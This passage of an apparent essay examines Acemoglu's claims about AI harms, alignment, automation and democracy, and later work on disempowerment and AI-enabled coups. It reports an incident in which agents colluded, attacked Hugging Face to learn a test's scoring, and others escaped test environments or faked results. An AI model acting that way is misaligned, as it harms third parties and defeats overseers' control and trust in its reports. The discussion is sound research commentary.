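The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The one sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Oddly, they rated the impact of both about the same, which makes the impact scale look like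 a poor measure.

These experiments cannot show what happens in parliaments or research councils. Participants read five headlines once and could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

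The evidence about institutions consists mostly of arguments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) favours dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. But money for research on superintelligence could come from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from research on bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticises the distraction argument step by step. One common step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms.

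President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is at least one counterexample. It followed months of public warnings about extinction, yet it covered discrimination, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows what the order would have contained without the warnings, so Acemoglu's "often distract" claim remains unproven for the institutions where distraction would matter most.

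### Alignment with an operator or with society

In the 2023 chapter, Acemoglu added that all the harms in his essay "can be thought of as rooted in a misalignment" between current AI and the objectives of society. This remark connects the two sides better than the argument about distraction does. He referred readers to a chapter in the same Handbook by Avital Balwit and Anton Korinek.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, the discussion-paper version of that chapter, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish the problem of direct alignment from that of social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

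Direct alignment can fail at several stages. Operators may not know what they really want, they may convey it badly, or the system may not turn the goal into the right actions. In one of the paper's examples, a developer, Ted, wants a program to screen job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are still biased, so Ted does not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system has direct alignment because it does what he wants, but it lacks social alignment because it also increases political polarisation, and Mark carries on despite this.

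Most of the harms in Acemoglu's essay resemble Mark's system. The platform that buys correlated data cheaply does what its owner intends, at its users' expense. Better engineering would not help because the owner's interests conflict with other people's, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and markets for a solution. The classic fear about superintelligence is a failure of direct alignment, in which even the operator loses control. Preventing that failure would not prevent the harms Acemoglu describes, and it could make them worse by giving a surveillance state or an intrusive employer tools they can control more reliably.

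The distinction also shows why "present" and "future" are poor labels for the two sides. Ted's biased program is both an ordinary present harm and a failure of direct alignment.

### Later attempts to relate the two kinds of risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also questions the division. In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, she distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative existential risk. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. The harms in Acemoglu's essay would then be possible causes of catastrophe. For example, a country where few people trust the news or the government would cope worse with a severe pandemic.

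*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could magnify other existential risks in this way. The paper describes its analysis as only a first step and calls for estimates of how likely the mechanisms are. Until such estimates exist, the accumulative account is a good reason to study both kinds of risk together but a weak basis for ranking them.

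The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Acemoglu. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They expect people to remain in control, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient over drastic restrictions aimed at superintelligence. They add an argument that Acemoglu's essay lacks, which is that if AI spreads slowly, people have time to notice its failures and correct them. The argument is weaker for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption, such as an accident inside an AI company.

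One such accident happened in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart began communicating during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI did not intend this, so it was a failure of direct alignment, and the victim was a real company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

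Misaligned behaviour is therefore a present harm too, so the alignment problem can no longer be dismissed as a future one. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the attack supports Alexander's point that AI can do damage no person intended, but it is weak evidence that AI will seek to destroy humanity. Acemoglu's economics still applies, because Hugging Face bore part of the cost of OpenAI's experiment, and a company that does not pay for the damage it causes will usually spend too little on preventing it. The incident supports his case for regulation more than it supports his low ranking of the alignment problem.

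Acemoglu has not clearly revised that ranking. In the August interview with Lichtenberg, he described a debate between people who are certain that AI will be good for everybody and a part of the left that refuses to admit it can do anything. He rejected both camps, but he did not mention Alexander's position that AI may be dangerous because it is becoming so capable. He still stressed political and economic danger. He said he did not think liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

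## Whether people keep political power when their work is not needed

Acemoglu's concern about dispensable workers goes back to "Harms of AI", which argues that elites make concessions partly because they need workers to cooperate, and that automation makes losing this cooperation less damaging to them. The argument builds on a theory he developed with James Robinson, who shared the Nobel prize with him and Johnson. In that theory, democracy survives when people are discontented enough with the alternative and the elite does not lose too much by sharing power. Workers can strike or work badly to hurt an elite that refuses. Owners of capital who have political influence may then push for democracy or redistribution to placate labour.

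In the 2023 chapter, Acemoglu extends this to the extreme case in which machines do most of the work that people do now. Workers could then become completely unnecessary in production, "thereby obliterating their political power". He refers readers to a chapter in the same Handbook by the political scientist Carles Boix on the economic and informational foundations of democracy.

### The price of cooperation

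The appendix to the chapter contains a small model of this argument. Output is

K^I × L^(1−I)

where K is capital, L is labour and I is the share of tasks that machines do. Workers think they deserve an income of w. If the market pays them less, elites have two options. They can tax themselves and top up workers' pay to w, which in the model also stands for political concessions such as lobbying less or giving workers more say. Or they can refuse, in which case workers stop cooperating and their productivity falls to a fraction d of its old level. The elites' income is then

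- if they pay: K^I × L^(1−I) − w × L
- if they refuse: I × K^I × (d × L)^(1−I)

Suppose K is 4, L is 1, w is 1 and d is 0.5, so that a breakdown halves what workers produce per hour.

| | Machines do 60% of tasks | Machines do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output if workers cooperate | 2.30 | 3.48 |
| Market wage | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Top-up needed to reach 1 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Elites' income if they pay it | 1.30 | 2.48 |
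| Elites' income if they refuse | 1.04 | 2.92 |

At 60 percent, elites pay the top-up because it costs them 0.08, while a breakdown would cost them 0.33 in lost profits. They stop paying at about 77 percent. At 90 percent, the top-up would cost them 0.65 and a breakdown only 0.21. Refusing then shrinks the economy from 3.48 to 3.25 and cuts workers' incomes from 1 to about 0.32, but elites still have more than if they had paid.

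The appendix omits the factor I from the refusal payoff. This gives elites the entire output, including the wages they still have to pay, and with these numbers they would refuse at every level of automation. Restoring the factor changes the numbers, but there is still a level of automation above which elites refuse. When machines do everything, workers add nothing to output, and any payment to them is a pure loss to elites.

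Acemoglu also claims that so-so automation is especially bad for democracy, and the example supports him. If K is 2 instead of 4, automating another tenth of all tasks raises output by about 7 percent instead of 15, and elites stop paying at about 32 percent automation instead of 77. Highly productive machines protect workers for a while because a strike destroys more output in a richer economy.

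The model can help explain why a threshold might exist, but it can't be used to estimate how close a real economy is to one. Labour's share of income in the model is 1 − I, so the United States, where labour gets roughly 60 percent, would have an I of about 40 percent. That is far below the first threshold but already past the second. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years, which suggests that workers are a long way from being completely dispensable.

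### What the model leaves out

Acemoglu fixes the income that workers expect, and his result is sensitive to that assumption. If workers demand half of whatever the economy produces, elites start refusing at about 64 percent. If workers settle for 0.5 instead of 1, elites keep paying until about 91 percent, though what workers get is worth less. People who have watched their neighbours lose their jobs might settle for less, so a country could formally keep its concessions while their value fell.

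He also treats elites as a single group. An individual employer would rather have other employers pay for social peace, so real elites might fail to make concessions even when they would gain from them as a class. The model's workers are also identical, and its production function lets machines compensate fairly easily for bad work. But if some tasks have no good substitute, a small number of electricians or port workers could stop a highly automated economy. They would have a lot of leverage, but they might use it only for themselves.

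The model's most important omission is voting. Pensioners in rich democracies do not work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A jobless majority could also vote for its own income. The comparison is imperfect, because pensioners live among workers whom elites still need and who expect to retire one day. But it shows that the model describes what elites would like to do, which a functioning democracy may prevent.

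### Surveillance and protest

Acemoglu treats protest as a separate reason for elites to compromise. He and Robinson have long argued that undemocratic rulers gave up power because they feared riots and uprisings. Facial recognition, software that finds dissent online, and schemes such as China's social-credit system could reduce that fear. Acemoglu thinks democracies also need protest. Even federal politicians who opposed racial segregation in the American South disliked the civil rights protests at first, because any federal action would provoke a backlash from Southern politicians. He argues that reform would have taken longer without civil disobedience.

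Acemoglu also models this. Citizens want a policy of 0 and elites want something higher. Elites choose a policy, citizens decide whether to protest, and a larger protest is more likely to force the policy back to 0. Suppose the elites' favourite policy is 1 and citizens differ in how burdensome they find protesting, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the chance of success equals the share of citizens who protest. If nobody can identify the protesters, elites do best by choosing 0.5. Half the citizens then protest, and they force the policy back to 0 half the time.

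If AI identifies every protester and the state imposes a punishment worth 0.2, elites raise their policy to 0.6, only 40 percent of citizens protest, and the protest succeeds 40 percent of the time. The average policy rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

The result is less certain for smaller improvements in surveillance than the appendix suggests, because the derivation there has a plus sign where there should be a minus. If the police can identify only a fixed number of people, a bigger crowd lowers the risk for everyone in it. A harsher policy may then lead people to protest faster than it did before, and elites may have no reason to harden their position. The result is most certain for a state that can identify nearly everybody.

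The chapter gives no data on how much surveillance reduces protest. It also treats work and protest in separate models, so neither covers a government that can both do without its workers and see who is protesting. Such a government would have less reason to compromise than either model implies.

### Three later accounts of losing power

Several works from 2025 consider that combined case. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because these systems cannot run without people. They think this dependence on human labour may matter more than the more visible controls of voting and consumer choice. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

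AI could remove each of these reasons. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs productive citizens less. A government with automated security forces does not have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

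In this account nearly everyone, including the people who now have the most power, loses it to AI systems and to institutions that no longer respond to human wishes. Nobody has to plan this, because firms and states that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that do not. In Acemoglu's account, by contrast, owners of capital end up in the strongest position. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect them for long, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

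Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe ordinary people losing power to states, AI companies and other large organisations. They argue that governments and employers spend money on people because they get taxes and profits back, and that this return on schools or salaries disappears once AI supplies the revenue. They expect companies to stop hiring entry-level workers first and then automate upwards until only senior managers remain. Social mobility would also end, because people without capital could not compete with those who had enough to buy superhuman labour.

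A coup would take away people's political power much faster. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. Everyone outside the small group of plotters would lose power to it, including most of the existing elite. The report identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to the people at the top, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

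This argument resembles Acemoglu's model, with officials and soldiers in place of workers. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today rely on other people to keep them in power. Replacing those people with machines removes their chance to refuse. But whether a machine obeys depends on its training. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. It also tests how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether this varies with the user's nationality or language. A model that refuses unlawful orders could provide some of the protection against coups that reluctant soldiers provide now, as long as the plotters cannot retrain it.

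The similarities between these works and "Harms of AI" are not evidence that the essay influenced them. The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment* has no entry under Acemoglu in its reference list. Drago and Laine cite his work with Johnson and Robinson on institutions when they discuss countries that depend on natural resources. *PowerBench* cites a 2005 work by Acemoglu and co-authors for the idea that people with political power shape the institutions that preserve it. These citations show that the latter two works draw on his older political economy.

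### The comparison with oil

*Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, a country whose government gets its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens' work. Many such countries are poor and badly governed. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion in the ground, but nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

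Oil does not always have this effect, however. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Autocrats took over both countries in the 1970s, and resources later brought in about $8,000 per person in each. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

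This fits Acemoglu's view of protest well, and it shows that a ruler can have good reasons to look after people whose work he does not need. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who gives way under threat can change his mind later, and that surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that the loss of work would not take away people's political power unless the government also became able to ignore unrest.

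Norway is the best-known exception. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway is a limited test because its citizens still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the state still needs people for administration and policing.

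Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to see whether the curse is taking hold. In the average rich country, that share was 11.5 percent in 2022. If AI profits push it towards the share that resource income reaches in Norway or Saudi Arabia, where it is about 75 percent, governments will depend much less on people's wages. The measure is easy to follow but crude, since a government can also raise the share by changing its tax rates.

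Drago and Laine take an older example, about weapons, from work by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could have bronze arms, and power became centralised. Iron later allowed states to arm large parts of the population, and economic inequality fell. The example supports the general idea that people have more power when rulers need many of them, and also shows that a later technology can reverse the effect of an earlier one.

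### Would the loss be permanent?

The reversal matters because *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an "effectively irreversible" loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating authority to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. They describe three successive steps, each of which needs its own evidence: people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. A society that delegates a great deal may still be able to replace its AI systems or take decisions back.

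They are right about the burden of proof. Acemoglu's models show that governments will have weaker reasons to listen to citizens, but showing that citizens can never recover is much harder. Stead and Hobbs likewise include entrenchment in their 2026 definition of extreme concentration, which *PowerBench* reports. Still, a loss of power could last for generations, and few people would take much comfort in knowing it wasn't permanent.

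Kulveit and colleagues argue that recovery would be difficult because the usual remedies depend on one another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can give them an income, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI culture gives it more control over what they believe. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on government to fix the economy. The argument shows that recovery could be hard, but not that it would be impossible.

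*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice that they were losing influence and to change the rules. This objection is weaker against Acemoglu's version of the argument than against scenarios in which machines replace people in almost every role, because so-so automation can weaken workers' position without great advances in AI.

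### Acemoglu's 2026 book

Acemoglu returned to the link between work and democracy in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026). According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu argues that elections and constitutional rights were never enough to sustain liberal democracy. People supported it because it promised shared prosperity, and that promise failed as rich countries moved away from industry. Educated voters took over the centre-left parties, which said little as inequality grew, and working-class voters moved to the right.

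On this account, workers were losing political influence long before AI could do much of their work. AI could make the loss worse, but pausing AI would not reverse it. The book calls for pro-worker AI, a stronger safety net, more redistribution, limits on the dominance of large technology companies and a stronger voice for workers. Acemoglu also wants liberal democracies to settle hard questions through persuasion and public participation. His example is the grassroots movement for abortion rights in Ireland, where many people changed their minds. He thinks agreement about AI has to form in a similar way.

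Acemoglu's model suggests that these proposals are not equally secure. A safety net is a transfer, and elites stop paying transfers once they no longer need workers' cooperation. Pro-worker AI keeps that cooperation valuable, so it also protects the other measures. Competition between governments can also make redistribution harder. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he does not oppose a wealth tax, but that it is less efficient in one city than across a country, because places compete for the rich. Drago and Laine expect the same problem between countries, because a state that taxed AI companies heavily to give everyone an income could fall behind its rivals.
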